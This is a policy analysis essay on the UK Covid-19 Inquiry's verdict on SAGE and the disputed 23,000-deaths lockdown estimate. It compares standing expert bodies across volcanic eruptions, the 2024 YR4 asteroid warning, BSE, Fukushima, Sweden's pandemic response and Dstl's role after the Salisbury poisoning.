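In *Module 1 report*, Hallett (2024) criticised groupthink in Britain's pandemic preparations. Her second report covers the decisions made during the pandemic, and she summarised the response of all four UK governments as "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). She found that misleading assurances from the health department and a general belief that Britain was well prepared had made the lack of urgency worse. She thought the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the advisory measures had been introduced before 16 March. Because they were not, she concluded that the lockdown was unavoidable and should have come a week sooner.

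Hallett was kinder to SAGE, concluding that it had worked well and given high-quality advice under great pressure, although ministers made the advice less effective by not stating their objectives. Her verdict is generous, since SAGE's leading members admit that they misjudged the speed of the epidemic. Her more specific criticisms concern how SAGE chose people, what it left out and how much it asked of its members.

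### Would locking down a week earlier have saved 23,000 lives?

The Inquiry's best-known estimate is that a lockdown on or just after 16 March would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020. It comes from a model that Knock, Whittles and colleagues described in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* (2021). They divided the population by age and tracked people as they became infected, went into hospital, and recovered or died, with care homes treated separately. They fitted the model to each English region's deaths, hospital admissions, test results and blood surveys, and let the trend in transmission change on the dates when government policy changed. They then reran the model with the lockdown a week earlier.

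In the team's simulations, an earlier lockdown reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (95% credible interval 15,900 to 38,400). The central estimate is therefore 23,000 fewer deaths, with a range of about 10,000 to 33,000. Locking down a week later raised deaths to 132,800. The team also warned that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn restrictions came earlier too.

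In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation complained about how the Inquiry had presented this work. The Inquiry's executive summary had stated that modelling "has established" the reduction in deaths. In *presentation of modelling in the module 2 report*, the regulator's head, Ed Humpherson, objected that no model could establish this. He had also checked with Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College epidemiologist who gave the figure to the Inquiry, which measures the modellers had assumed came a week earlier. These were the voluntary measures of 16 March as well as the lockdown.

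In the model, people begin to keep apart on 9 March and the lockdown follows on 16 March. But the Inquiry was describing a lockdown on 16 March with no week of distancing advice before it. That would presumably have saved fewer than 23,000 lives, because the virus would have spread freely for another week.

In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary conceded that "established" was too definite and promised stronger checks on statistics in future summaries. He noted that the main report used more careful words, and that the published paper had not made clear that the voluntary measures moved too. He stood by the finding that lockdown should have come a week earlier, saying it rested on all the evidence and not on one model.

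The estimates depend heavily on the method. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* used another model, also with both the voluntary measures and the lockdown starting a week earlier, and estimated 34,000 fewer deaths by 1 June. It suggested that the time in full lockdown could have fallen from 69 days to 35.

Simon Wood, a statistician at Edinburgh, raised a more basic objection. Deaths are a more reliable record than cases, and doctors know roughly how long fatal infections last, so he worked backwards from the dates of deaths to estimate the dates of infection. In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, Wood (2020) found that fatal infections were probably already falling before the full lockdown began. In Sweden, which had no full lockdown, they started to fall only a day or two later. If he is right, people's own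 caution and the measures of 16 March had already reversed the epidemic's growth.

In his contribution to the Discussion of "Statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response", the mathematician Oliver Johnson (2025) replied that the speed at which infections fall also matters. His example was the lockdown of early 2021, when deaths fell by 28% a week. He calculated that 65,100 people would have died over the same period if deaths had fallen by only 10% a week. Nobody knows what the rate would have been without a lockdown, and Johnson used 10% only as an illustration.

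These objections weaken the case for compulsion more than the case for speed. If Wood's result is correct, the voluntary measures worked, and starting them a week earlier would have saved many lives. The 23,000 figure is a reasonable central estimate of the deaths that resulted from taking every measure a week late. It doesn't show how many of those deaths a lockdown alone would have prevented, and it leaves out whatever harm a lockdown does.

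### Whose views did SAGE leave out?

Vallance and Whitty chose the first participants for their knowledge of epidemics, including people who had worked on Ebola modelling. Vallance acknowledged a tendency to appoint scientists who were already "known". Leon Danon, a Bristol modeller who sat on SPI-M-O, said that teams from Imperial College and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had dominated it, which made its advice less robust. The government did have lists of leading experts for different types of crisis, according to the Institute for Government's *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)*, but Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired SPI-B, said that nobody had time for a systematic search, and that only people who could get away from their jobs and home commitments could contribute much.

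New groups also had to get to know each other. Medley described the early links between modellers and behavioural scientists as "non-existent". This was a serious gap, because epidemic models usually assume that people don't change their behaviour until the government intervenes. If Wood is right, they changed it considerably before the government ordered them to. The same separation reappeared during the 2022 mpox outbreak, which suggests that the contacts made during Covid-19 had not lasted.

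SAGE adopted its single agreed statement because Dame Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the swine flu response had recommended that ministers receive one rounded account of the science. As a result, the minutes left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an Edinburgh epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, argued that this gave ministers too few options and steered them towards a particular policy. Sir Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, gave the best reply, which was that a prime minister handed five opinions will ask his chief advisers which to believe and end up relying on one person's judgement. Hallett preferred to keep the consensus but wanted the minutes to state how confident the scientists were, which SAGE had done only occasionally.

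Roger Koppl, who later led the study of advisory bodies as scapegoats, made the more radical argument in 2021 that competition between experts is the best protection against bad advice. He argued that the danger is greatest when one body or a few disciplines have a monopoly on advice.

Britain's official science advisers faced some unplanned competition. In spring 2020 Sir David King, a former government chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group called Independent SAGE, which held open meetings. On 20 September the prime minister heard from dissenting scientists, including Carl Heneghan of Oxford and Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist. The government then decided against a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. Hallett thinks such a lockdown might have shortened or even prevented the national one in November.

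We don't know whether the September meeting changed the decision, but it points to a difficulty with Koppl's proposal. A minister who hears competing experts can choose the ones who agree with him. Competition is probably safer among the scientists, before they advise anyone. SPI-M-O already had some of this competition, since its teams built separate models. They still made the mistake about doubling times, perhaps because they all depended on the same limited data.

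### Secrecy and "following the science"

At first the public could not examine SAGE's advice, because the group normally published its minutes only after an emergency had ended. The government released some papers on 20 March 2020, most participants' names on 4 May and all the minutes so far on 29 May. Susan Michie, a behavioural scientist at University College London, said this secrecy was the main reason for forming Independent SAGE.

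Ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April. Alex Thomas of the Institute for Government, an expert witness to the Inquiry, thought they used it as a "shield" to hide their part in unpopular decisions. This fits the suspicion that governments like having experts to blame, although ministers may have just wanted to sound reassuring. Either way, outsiders could not check what the science was or whether ministers were following it.

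### The missing economists

No equivalent of SAGE advised on the economy. According to The Spectator, Ferguson said that ministers never asked SAGE for measures that would minimise economic and social harm, although it could have produced them. Economic advice came mainly from the Treasury, one of the most permanent institutions in British government.

The Treasury had no model of how a pandemic would affect the economy. Clare Lombardelli, its chief economic adviser at the time, said that it could not meaningfully estimate the overall cost of a lockdown. She had a point, because the cost should be measured against an economy in which infections are rising and frightened people are staying at home even without a lockdown, rather than against a normal economy. Nobody could predict how those people would behave, yet the Treasury did not consult SPI-B, the government's own group of behavioural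 scientists.

It also gave firm advice without this comparison. In September 2020 a paper for the chancellor called a circuit breaker "catastrophic" and recommended pushing back strongly, but did not analyse the economic effects of going without one. In October the prime minister was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis".

Officials discussed an economic version of SAGE in June 2020 but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury had enough expertise. Hallett judged this confidence "misplaced". In January 2021 the government gave departments a simplified epidemic model, meant as a teaching aid, and the Treasury altered it. Dame Angela McLean, then the defence ministry's chief scientific adviser, had already found serious flaws in another Treasury model and said she had no confidence in the Treasury's ability to modify this one. The Treasury had permanent staff, data and money,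 but it lacked the right specialists and did not realise how much it needed outsiders.

### Volunteers for two years

Most of SAGE's outside participants received no pay for their time. Van-Tam, a government employee, recalled working about 16 hours a day, seven days a week, at the beginning. Catherine Noakes, an environmental engineer who chaired one sub-group, thought some officials had forgotten that university scientists had other jobs. Departments added to the workload by sending requests straight to sub-groups, sometimes with deadlines she called almost impossible. SPI-M-O was overwhelmed by the many requests to model very specific policies, and Vallance said the questions were often too detailed for the evidence available.

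This probably affected the advice. SPI-B had no resources to search and summarise the polls and rapid studies its advice depended on. Medley said that his colleagues made up for the shortage of staff by working longer hours, and that this may have hurt their performance. The government officials who chaired SAGE were exhausted too, so employing the experts would not have solved the problem unless the government also hired more of them.

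Some people also threatened the scientists. Whitty needed police protection for nine months, and strangers threatened to cut the throats of Van-Tam's family. Devi Sridhar, an Edinburgh professor who advised the Scottish government without pay, told the Inquiry she did not know whether she would do it again. If other experts share her doubts, a system that relies on volunteers could struggle to recruit them.

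### How much was the design to blame?

In a closing statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Government Office for Science argued that nobody had offered the Inquiry a convincing alternative to SAGE. It thought many criticisms came from misunderstanding SAGE's role, which was to advise, not decide. The office had run SAGE's secretariat and so was defending its own work, but Hallett largely agreed. She saw no need for fundamental change and thought one of SAGE's advantages was that it could bring in new people as the question changed.

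In a December 2020 report, the Institute for Government warned that ministers had to get better at using and communicating scientific advice. The Inquiry later described the culture at the centre of government as "toxic and chaotic".

SAGE's temporary design explains little of the delay before the first lockdown in England. The group was meeting by January. The modellers who misjudged the epidemic's doubling time came largely from SPI-M, a long-standing committee on pandemics, so making SAGE permanent would not have removed the error. More testing might have exposed it sooner. Vallance blamed years of cuts to the science budget of Public Health England, the permanent health protection agency, and said that sending its research out to universities had left it with limited capability. The agency's entire budget for 2019/20 was £287 million. The government later allocated £37 billion to testing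 and contact tracing, which gives some idea of the cost of building such a system in a hurry.

Improvised arrangements did more obvious harm in Northern Ireland and Wales. Northern Ireland had no group of its own to interpret SAGE's papers for ministers until 27 April 2020. Hallett found that setting one up had to wait for one man, the health department's chief scientific adviser, who was ill from mid-February until 23 March. Wales had no representative at SAGE until 11 February because the invitation had gone to an adviser whose job did not include health.

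The autumn of 2020 is a better test of ministers, because by then SAGE was well established, its data had improved and officials had begun sorting the requests for advice. The British government still imposed weak restrictions despite warnings. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October to do more but did not begin its two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. All three governments had access to SAGE, so its design can't explain why they acted so differently.

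Ministers also had trouble understanding and using the advice. On 22 July 2020, four months after the first lockdown began, Vallance wrote in his private notes that the prime minister had struggled with doubling times and "just couldn't get it". That autumn the government helped justify the second lockdown with worst-case scenarios that were not meant as forecasts, and critics attacked the modellers when the worst did not happen. Hallett suggested a short training course in such concepts for ministers and officials. The course would help, but the start of an emergency would be late to begin learning about exponential growth.

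Wrong science, missing data and hesitant ministers all contributed to the slow response in March 2020, and the evidence does not show exactly how much each was to blame. Advisers who overestimated how much time they had could hardly have persuaded ministers to act sooner. By the autumn, ministers were mostly at fault.

### What the government agreed to change

Hallett recommended keeping SAGE and fixing the parts that had failed. In its response of 25 March 2026, the UK Government (2026) said it broadly agreed with her, but its promises on SAGE were more cautious than that suggests.

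| Hallett's recommendation | The government's reply |
|---|---|
| Keep a register of willing experts from all four nations and refresh it through open calls for applications | It already has a register. It will refresh its selection processes during 2026 and "explore options" for open calls as a longer-term ambition |
| Publish scientific, economic and social advice, and the minutes of expert groups, as early as possible | It will try to publish SAGE's papers and minutes as soon as practicable, but the government of the day may hold back advice that could cause harm |
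| Invite Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to SAGE from the start of an emergency | Done. Their chief scientific advisers may observe from the outset, and their chief medical officers will be invited in health emergencies that concern them |
| Give participants standard terms, including payment when advising takes them away from their jobs | It will update the terms by 2027 and write guidance on when their employers may receive compensation |

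The hesitation over open calls is partly justified, because officials would have to assess many applicants and a register with too many names would be hard to use in a crisis. The government also pointed out that no register could cover every emergency, so it will still need ways to find people quickly. But without open calls, officials will probably keep finding the people they already know, as Vallance worried they had in 2020.

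Hallett also asked for the scientists' terms to include payment, but the government promised only guidance on when universities and companies might be compensated for long absences. The government kept the option of not publishing advice in a new kind of emergency, which is when outside scientists would be most useful in finding mistakes.

Economic modelling got even less attention. Hallett urged the Treasury to include economic modelling in pandemic planning and to bring in outside experts where it lacked its own, but she did not make this a numbered recommendation. In its response, the government addressed her numbered recommendations and passed her other findings to policy teams.

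Some of the government structures around SAGE have changed. The government's crisis manual, updated in April 2025, recommends one cabinet committee for strategy and another for operations, and officials have drafted plans for a pandemic taskforce to coordinate advice and data. They tested parts of the taskforce in Exercise Pegasus, a national pandemic exercise in September and October 2025, and promised to report the lessons in winter 2026.

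## Have standing expert bodies handled extreme risks better?

SAGE's members changed with each emergency, so its record doesn't show how well a body of permanent specialists would have done. Two volcanic eruptions allow a more direct comparison. When Nevado del Ruiz erupted in 1985, Colombia had almost no volcano specialists of its own, and about 23,000 people died. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the Philippines had a permanent volcano institute and help from an experienced American team. That eruption was far larger but initially killed only a few hundred people.

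### Nevado del Ruiz, 1985

The main danger to the towns below Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano in Colombia, was lahars. These fast mudflows form when an eruption melts ice and the water picks up ash and rock. In 1845 a lahar killed about 1,000 people and crossed the future site of the town of Armero. By 1985 few Colombians still thought of volcanoes as a threat. That year the country's Civil Defence published a booklet on about a dozen kinds of disaster that did not mention volcanoes, according to *Preeruption Awareness and Preparedness*, a US National Academies study of the 1985 eruption.

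The volcano showed signs of unrest for almost a year before it erupted. Climbers began to report earthquakes and plumes of gas in December 1984. In March 1985 a United Nations scientist recommended seismographs, a hazard map and an evacuation plan. The first four seismographs arrived in July, around the time officials formed a Ruiz Volcanic Risk Committee. By August the instruments were recording 5 to 20 earthquakes a day. The national geology and mining institute, INGEOMINAS, pointed out that such earthquakes had accompanied large eruptions about a quarter of the time.

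INGEOMINAS finished a preliminary hazard map on 7 October, five weeks before the disaster. It could not predict when Ruiz would erupt, but it put the chance of catastrophic lahars in an eruption at 100%. Both this map and a revised version in November showed mud covering all of Armero. Copies reached local civil defence offices.

Members of Congress complained that INGEOMINAS and Civil Defence might frighten the public, and local officials also feared a panic. The National Academies team found no evidence that the warnings had caused one. In the time it had, Civil Defence bought radios and ambulance tyres, counted the people living along the rivers and sent volunteers to talk to them, but the volunteers knew little about lahars.

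On 13 November the regional emergency committee met at 5 p.m. Ash was already falling in the north of the region, and the committee asked the police to warn their stations to prepare for mudflows. It then discussed the agenda for a larger meeting two days later on improving the emergency plans. Before the meeting ended, the Red Cross reported by radio that the abnormal conditions had stopped. One survivor remembered a fire engine driving through Armero at about 6 p.m. and telling people to stay at home, according to Flórez and Garzón in *How the Armero tragedy changed volcanology in Colombia*. The mudflows came about five hours later. A public brochure had already given people better advice, to leave the riverbanks and stay high in the hills.

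In *The 1985 Nevado del Ruiz volcano catastrophe*, Voight (1990) blamed "cumulative human error" rather than technical failure or bad luck. Officials did not want to pay for an early evacuation or be responsible for a false alarm, and the geologists could not tell them which night to evacuate. A permanent observatory would not have removed that dilemma, but it could have drawn the hazard map years earlier and given officials time to decide what they would do when ash began to fall. A government volcanologist told Flórez and Garzón that Colombia had no institution in charge of volcanoes in 1985.

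Colombia then built a network of observatories with foreign help. Scientists issued daily updates and called for evacuations before Ruiz erupted again in 1989, and nobody died in the eruption. This was an easier test than it looks, because Armero no longer existed and people in the surrounding valleys did not need to be persuaded that the volcano was dangerous.

### Pinatubo, 1991

The United States founded the Volcano Disaster Assistance Program in 1986 in response to the Ruiz disaster (US Geological Survey [USGS], 2016). USGS ran it with the American foreign aid agency. The programme keeps specialists and portable instruments ready to help other countries' volcano observatories. USGS reports in *Award Winning U.S. Geological Survey Partnership* (2025) that its team has 24 experts and has responded to more than 70 major crises since 1986, or nearly two a year.

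Pinatubo had been quiet for about 500 years when small steam explosions began in early April 1991. The Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology (PHIVOLCS) started monitoring immediately and soon declared a danger zone of 10 kilometres around the volcano. An American team joined within a few weeks. The two teams set up instruments and studied the deposits from earlier eruptions, which showed how far the next one might reach. They issued urgent warnings, and civil and military leaders ordered evacuations before the main eruption on 15 June.

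About a million people lived in the region. USGS's *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs* (1997) gives a death toll of about 250 in the lowlands, where wet ash brought down thousands of roofs. About 20,000 Aeta people lived on the slopes, and all but about 20 of them got out before the eruption destroyed their villages. The two agencies estimate that their forecasts saved 5,000 to 20,000 lives.

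They also compared the property saved with the cost of saving it:

| Item | Millions of US dollars |
|---|---|
| Monitoring and forecasting during the crisis | Under 1.5 |
| Share of earlier research and equipment | About 15 |
| Evacuating, housing and feeding people | About 40 |
| **Total cost** | **About 56** |
| Losses avoided at US bases | 200 to 275 |
| Damage avoided to airliners | 50 to 100 |

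USGS concludes that the savings in property alone were at least five times the cost, but its minimum figure of $250 million is about four and a half times $56 million. The $15 million included for earlier work also understates the investment, because it is only a tenth of what the two agencies spent on volcano hazards in the 1980s. Nobody knew in 1980 which volcano would erupt, so arguably the whole $150 million should count. That would raise the total cost to roughly $190 million, which is still less than the property saved, though not by much.

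Most of that property was aircraft and equipment at American military bases. A standing team that forecast an equally large eruption near poor farming villages would save far less property, so the lives saved are the better argument for the programme. At $100,000 a life, the lowest figure in the range USGS cites from other studies, 5,000 lives would be worth another $500 million.

The number of lives saved is uncertain because it depends on how many people would have stayed without a warning. USGS accepts that some of the Aeta might have left anyway because the explosions and earthquakes had alarmed them. USGS was also estimating the value of its own work. Hoblitt, a scientist quoted in Live Science's *Pinatubo*, gives the eruption's timing much of the credit for the evacuation. Even with the forecast, lahars (volcanic mudflows) raised the death toll to more than 700 over the following years.

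Even so, Ruiz and Pinatubo are probably the best evidence for standing capacity. The scientists at Pinatubo had about ten weeks between the first explosions and the main eruption, far less time than those at Ruiz, but they began with trained staff and tested equipment. The officials they advised were also willing to evacuate people, and it is hard to say how much of the difference in outcome was due to that.

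### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) is also permanent, but its members are observatories and space agencies that carry on with their own work and share their measurements. By February 2025 it had 61 signatories from 28 countries, and a NASA official coordinated it. A companion body, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, considers how space agencies might deflect an asteroid.

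A telescope in Chile found the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Within about a day, automatic systems had identified a small chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032. It was probably 40 to 90 metres wide, so an impact might have caused blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. That would have been a disaster for a city rather than the world, but astronomers would use the same system for a larger object.

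Under criteria from 2017, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) warns governments when an object more than about 10 metres wide has a greater than 1% chance of hitting Earth, so it did not have to debate whether to report asteroid 2024 YR4. The asteroid's estimated chance of impact passed 1% on 27 January 2025. Two days later, IAWN issued *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032*, its first formal warning, and the United Nations passed it to member states.

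At IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025), on 4 February, members decided to report again if the probability of impact rose above 10%, the agreed threshold for starting to plan on the ground, or fell below 1%. They would also report if it was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view in about April. The figures below come from IAWN and Sky at Night Magazine (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Estimated chance of impact | Formal notice |
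|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% | |
| 29 January | 1.3% | First warning |
| 18 February | 3.1% | |
| 19 February | 1.5% | |
| 20 February | 0.28% | |
| 23 February | 0.004% | All-clear the next day |

This rise and sudden fall did not mean that the early estimates were wrong. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line a million kilometres long, and every point on the line is equally likely. Earth is on the line and is about 12,800 kilometres wide, so the chance of impact is about 1.3%. Better measurements might shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.2%, although the asteroid's path has not changed. Further measurements will usually shorten the line until it no longer includes Earth, and the chance then drops to almost zero. Real calculations also account for some points being more likely than others.

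IAWN had explained in its first notice that the probability of impact might rise to "a couple tens of percent" but would more likely drop below 1%. Readers of the notice had less reason to panic when the probability more than doubled, or to feel misled when it fell sharply.

The measurements needed organising because the asteroid was moving away and growing fainter, and by mid-February only very large telescopes could see it. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how IAWN helped observers avoid duplicating work while keeping enough overlap to catch an error at any one telescope. Three centres also calculated the orbit separately and compared results, which did not agree exactly. On 18 February, the European Space Agency put the chance of impact at 2.8% (ESA, 2025).

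We can't credit the network with saving anyone, since the asteroid was going to miss whether or not anybody watched it. Astronomers had also coped without IAWN in 2004, when the much larger asteroid Apophis briefly had an almost 3% chance of hitting Earth. They ruled out that impact within days, after finding old images of the asteroid in an archive. The later case is good evidence only that a permanent network can publish an alarming estimate, revise it in public and withdraw it without muddle. The network's decision was also easy because a notice causes almost no disruption, whereas an evacuation order at Ruiz would have emptied a town of some 30,000 people, perhaps for weeks.

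### BSE in Britain

Britain's experience with the cattle disease BSE is much less encouraging. The agriculture ministry first relied on a temporary four-person working party, formed in 1988 and led by the zoologist Sir Richard Southwood. None of the four had done active research on this family of diseases, according to The Scientist's *BSE inquiry out in the open*. They thought the risk to humans was remote but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. Ministers and officials repeated the assessment that the risk was remote much more often than the warning.

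In 1990 the government created a standing group, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), which could follow the research as it developed. Evidence accumulated that BSE did not behave like scrapie, the sheep disease that had seemed harmless to people. According to the BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000), the government did not conceal this evidence, but it did not tell the public that the danger to humans now looked greater. It kept saying beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 it announced that BSE had probably infected people. The human form, variant CJD, has since killed 178 people in Britain.

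The inquiry, under the judge Lord Phillips, concluded that officials sincerely believed the risk was remote and wanted to prevent an overreaction. It called their campaign of reassurance "a mistake", in a passage that a minister read to the House of Lords (Hansard, 2000). It also criticised the scientists. According to The Independent, it found that advisory committees had repeatedly softened their assessments to avoid alarming the public. A medical commentary, *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD*, put more of the blame on the government, accusing it of manipulating SEAC and wrongly pushing the committee into a public policy-making role.

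A standing committee inherited a reassuring message from a temporary one and did not correct it for six years. Being permanent may even have made the message harder to correct. Members who have helped to reassure the public have something to lose by changing their minds, and a committee that meets officials regularly will come to share some of the officials' worries.

Another permanent body, the CJD Surveillance Unit, did better. Set up in 1990, it looked for unusual cases of CJD. The BSE Inquiry found that scientists had identified variant CJD and its probable link to BSE as early as was reasonably possible. The unit had its own data and a specific thing to look for. SEAC had the harder and more political job of judging what other people's data meant while ministers waited to announce the answer.

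### Fukushima's regulator

Japan had a permanent nuclear regulator when a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi power station on 11 March 2011. The wave cut off almost all the plant's electricity, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the accident was man-made and that the government, regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, could have prevented it. The regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cause a total loss of power, but the regulator had not made TEPCO act.

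The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power. Its officials moved between jobs every few years, as Japanese civil servants usually do, so few built up deep knowledge of reactors. The companies knew more than their inspectors, and the commission found that they had used this advantage to delay or weaken new rules. Naoto Kan, then the prime minister, later recalled that when he asked the agency's head during the crisis whether he was a nuclear specialist, the man replied that he had studied economics.

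Japan also had a standing Nuclear Safety Commission, one of the country's most senior expert bodies, but its specialist knowledge did not keep it from writing a mistake into the rules. In its guidelines, the commission told designers that they did not need to plan for a long loss of mains and backup power, because engineers could expect to restore it quickly.

A temporary group of advisers would hardly have regulated the plant better, because someone has to inspect reactors every year. But the case shows that a permanent office does not provide in-house capacity if its staff keep leaving and its information comes from the company. The American regulators in Houston during the Deepwater Horizon spill had much the same weakness.

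Plant owners' decisions also mattered, along with the regulator's failings. The same agency oversaw the Onagawa nuclear plant, which was closer to the earthquake's epicentre but shut down safely, largely because its owner had chosen to build it on higher ground. A stronger regulator might have forced TEPCO to take similar care.

### Sweden in the pandemic

Sweden's arrangement came closest to the opposite of Britain's, because its permanent Public Health Agency led the response to Covid-19. Sweden relied at first on voluntary measures and kept primary schools open. Koppl and colleagues note that it brought in more binding rules later in 2020 and, in January 2021, a law allowing further restrictions.

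Sweden's Corona Commission, a government inquiry, published its final report in February 2022. It thought that relying mainly on advice and voluntary action had been basically right, but concluded that Sweden responded too slowly at first and should have taken stronger measures in February and March 2020. It criticised the government for depending too one-sidedly on the Public Health Agency, where one person, the director-general, was ultimately responsible for the assessments. The commission thought ministers should have taken the lead and sought other opinions.

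Koppl and colleagues regard the agency's independence as a strength, and they make a similar point about Britain's standing vaccination committee, which had a wider range of members than SAGE, including lay people, and largely opposed vaccinating children under 16 against Covid-19. The Swedish commission, however, worried that if ministers can't easily overrule an agency and have no other source of advice, they may stop questioning it. Some Swedish scientists did question the agency from outside. Pielke lists their group with Independent SAGE as an example of "shadow" advice, so having a permanent agency did not prevent that kind of split among scientists.

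Death rates do not settle the argument, because Sweden's relative performance depends on the measure and the years covered. By the end of 2020 Sweden had recorded roughly ten times as many Covid-19 deaths per person as Norway. Sweden later compared better on excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that Sweden had about 56 excess deaths per 100,000 people a year in 2020 and 2021, against about 109 in Britain and almost none in Norway. Several studies that also covered 2022 found that Sweden had some of the lowest excess mortality in Europe, partly because deaths in Norway and Finland rose that year.

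These findings are compatible, because Sweden probably lost lives by acting late in the first wave but still had lower excess mortality than most of Europe over the whole period. The results depend on which earlier years researchers use to calculate expected deaths and which countries they choose for comparison. Sweden also differs from Britain in ways unrelated to scientific advice, such as its many single-person households. Excess mortality doesn't directly measure the quality of advice either, since Sweden's agency could have given poor advice to people who were careful anyway.

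### Why the cases cannot settle the question

No one has produced a clean estimate of how much difference standing bodies make, and there is good reason to doubt that anyone could, because there are very few cases. Suppose there were six emergencies, three with standing bodies and three with temporary ones, and every standing body succeeded while every temporary one failed. If the type of body made no difference, and three of the six were bound to go well, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance of that split, and the real record is much less clear-cut.

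The hazards also differ in how easy they are to predict. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion, and they find out within weeks whether their forecast is improving. Volcanologists may have months of warning but no date for an eruption. BSE took years to produce symptoms in people, so a bad assessment could go unnoticed for a long time. A comparison of IAWN with SEAC therefore reflects differences between the hazards at least as much as differences between the committees.

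It is also hard to separate the effect of a permanent body from the conditions that led to it. Governments tend to create these bodies after a disaster, when the public is frightened and officials are ready to listen. In Colombia, the same catastrophe led to the observatories and made the valley communities attentive. Rich countries with competent administrations can also afford more standing expertise, and might have handled a crisis fairly well without it.

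Success is hard to count because it often leaves no trace. If a regulator makes a company raise a sea wall and no tsunami comes, the wall looks like a waste of money. If one does come and the wall holds, the plant gets little press coverage, and far fewer people have heard of Onagawa than of Fukushima. This biases the record against standing bodies, since prevention is a large part of their job. But the agencies often write the accounts of their own successes, which biases the record in their favour. The American volcano programme's 70 crises might be enough for a proper study, but the study would have to include false alarms, eruptions the team missed, and volcanoes where nobody called the team in.

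Such accounts may also omit the costs of preparedness. After the Colombian volcano Galeras became active in 2004, officials classed the district of Mapachico as a risk zone. A local Indigenous leader told Flórez and Garzón that building and investment had stopped and land had lost so much value that residents could not afford to move.

### What the successes had in common

With so few cases, any list of features that lead to success is a hypothesis. Still, the asteroid network, the CJD Surveillance Unit and the teams at Pinatubo all made their own observations rather than depending on a company or ministry for them. SEAC and Japan's regulator had much less of this independence. Measurements were not enough on their own, since Colombia's geologists also had some, but it is hard to think of a success without them.

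More than one group could also check the results. Philippine and American scientists worked together at Pinatubo, and three centres calculated the path of 2024 YR4. At IAWN's February meeting, orbit specialists said that comparing different software and assumptions had been useful, and that having several centres provided a backup if one went offline. Sweden had one dominant agency, and the country's inquiry thought ministers should have looked beyond it.

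Agreed rules helped people to act before they were certain. IAWN had its 1% threshold, and PHIVOLCS drew a danger zone at Pinatubo long before anyone knew how large the eruption would be. At Ruiz the committee saw ash falling but had no rule that ashfall should trigger an evacuation. The pressure limits at the Macondo well served the same purpose as IAWN's threshold. Rules of this kind do not require a permanent body, but a permanent body has more time to write them and more reason to keep them up to date.

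Practice may matter most. No single country has enough dangerous eruptions to keep a crisis team in training, but the American programme works on volcanoes around the world, so it handles a new crisis roughly every six months. Astronomers see an asteroid that deserves a little extra attention a few times a year, and they follow nearly all of them with the same telescopes and software they would need for a real threat. A body that deals with only one country's pandemics or reactor accidents doesn't get cases this regularly and has to rely on exercises. The space agencies also hold exercises, and they interrupted one about an imaginary asteroid to deal with the real asteroid 2024 YR4.

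## What do defence research agencies contribute?

Armed forces fund research every year, whether or not there is an emergency. Defence agencies can therefore keep laboratories, specialists and security clearances that a civilian ministry might struggle to justify for a hazard it may never face. Britain and the United States mostly maintain this capacity through permanent laboratories, agencies that fund outside projects, contracted institutes, and panels of security-cleared scientists who serve part-time.

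### Porton Down and the Salisbury poisoning

Dstl's chemical and biological laboratories are at Porton Down, a few miles from Salisbury. On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the city centre. Paramedics suspected an opiate overdose, which is far more common than nerve agent poisoning and causes many of the same symptoms.

Hughes (2025) reports in *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess* that the police and a hospital consultant each looked up Skripal's name on the internet that evening. A police officer trained in chemical and radiological incidents thought of organophosphates, the class of chemicals that includes nerve agents. During the night a senior officer telephoned scientific advisers several times, but they generally discounted radiation and did nothing to strengthen the suspicion of organophosphates.

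The next day a hospital microbiologist who had some training in such attacks spoke to Dstl. Nerve agents block cholinesterase, an enzyme that keeps nerve signals under control. Tests showed that it was blocked in both patients, and further tests identified a Novichok, a type of nerve agent. Dstl's experts worked closely with the doctors, and both patients survived.

Lovegrove (2018), then the defence ministry's top civil servant, wrote in *Experts in security, at home and abroad* that Dstl's quick identification had allowed the hospital to design life-saving treatment. Hughes gives more of the credit to the hospital, whose doctors were already considering organophosphates because of the patients' low temperature and missing reflexes. Dstl could help once somebody thought to call it, which required people outside the laboratory who knew a little about its subject.

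Dstl then had to do its usual work on a much larger scale. Its staff worked in shifts around the clock and took more than 1,000 samples from the city. They ran up to 100 blood tests a day, many of them on police officers and soldiers, compared with about 40 a week normally. They could not find all the poison. Dawn Sturgess, who lived in Salisbury, was exposed to the same Novichok in June from a bottle in nearby Amesbury and died in July.

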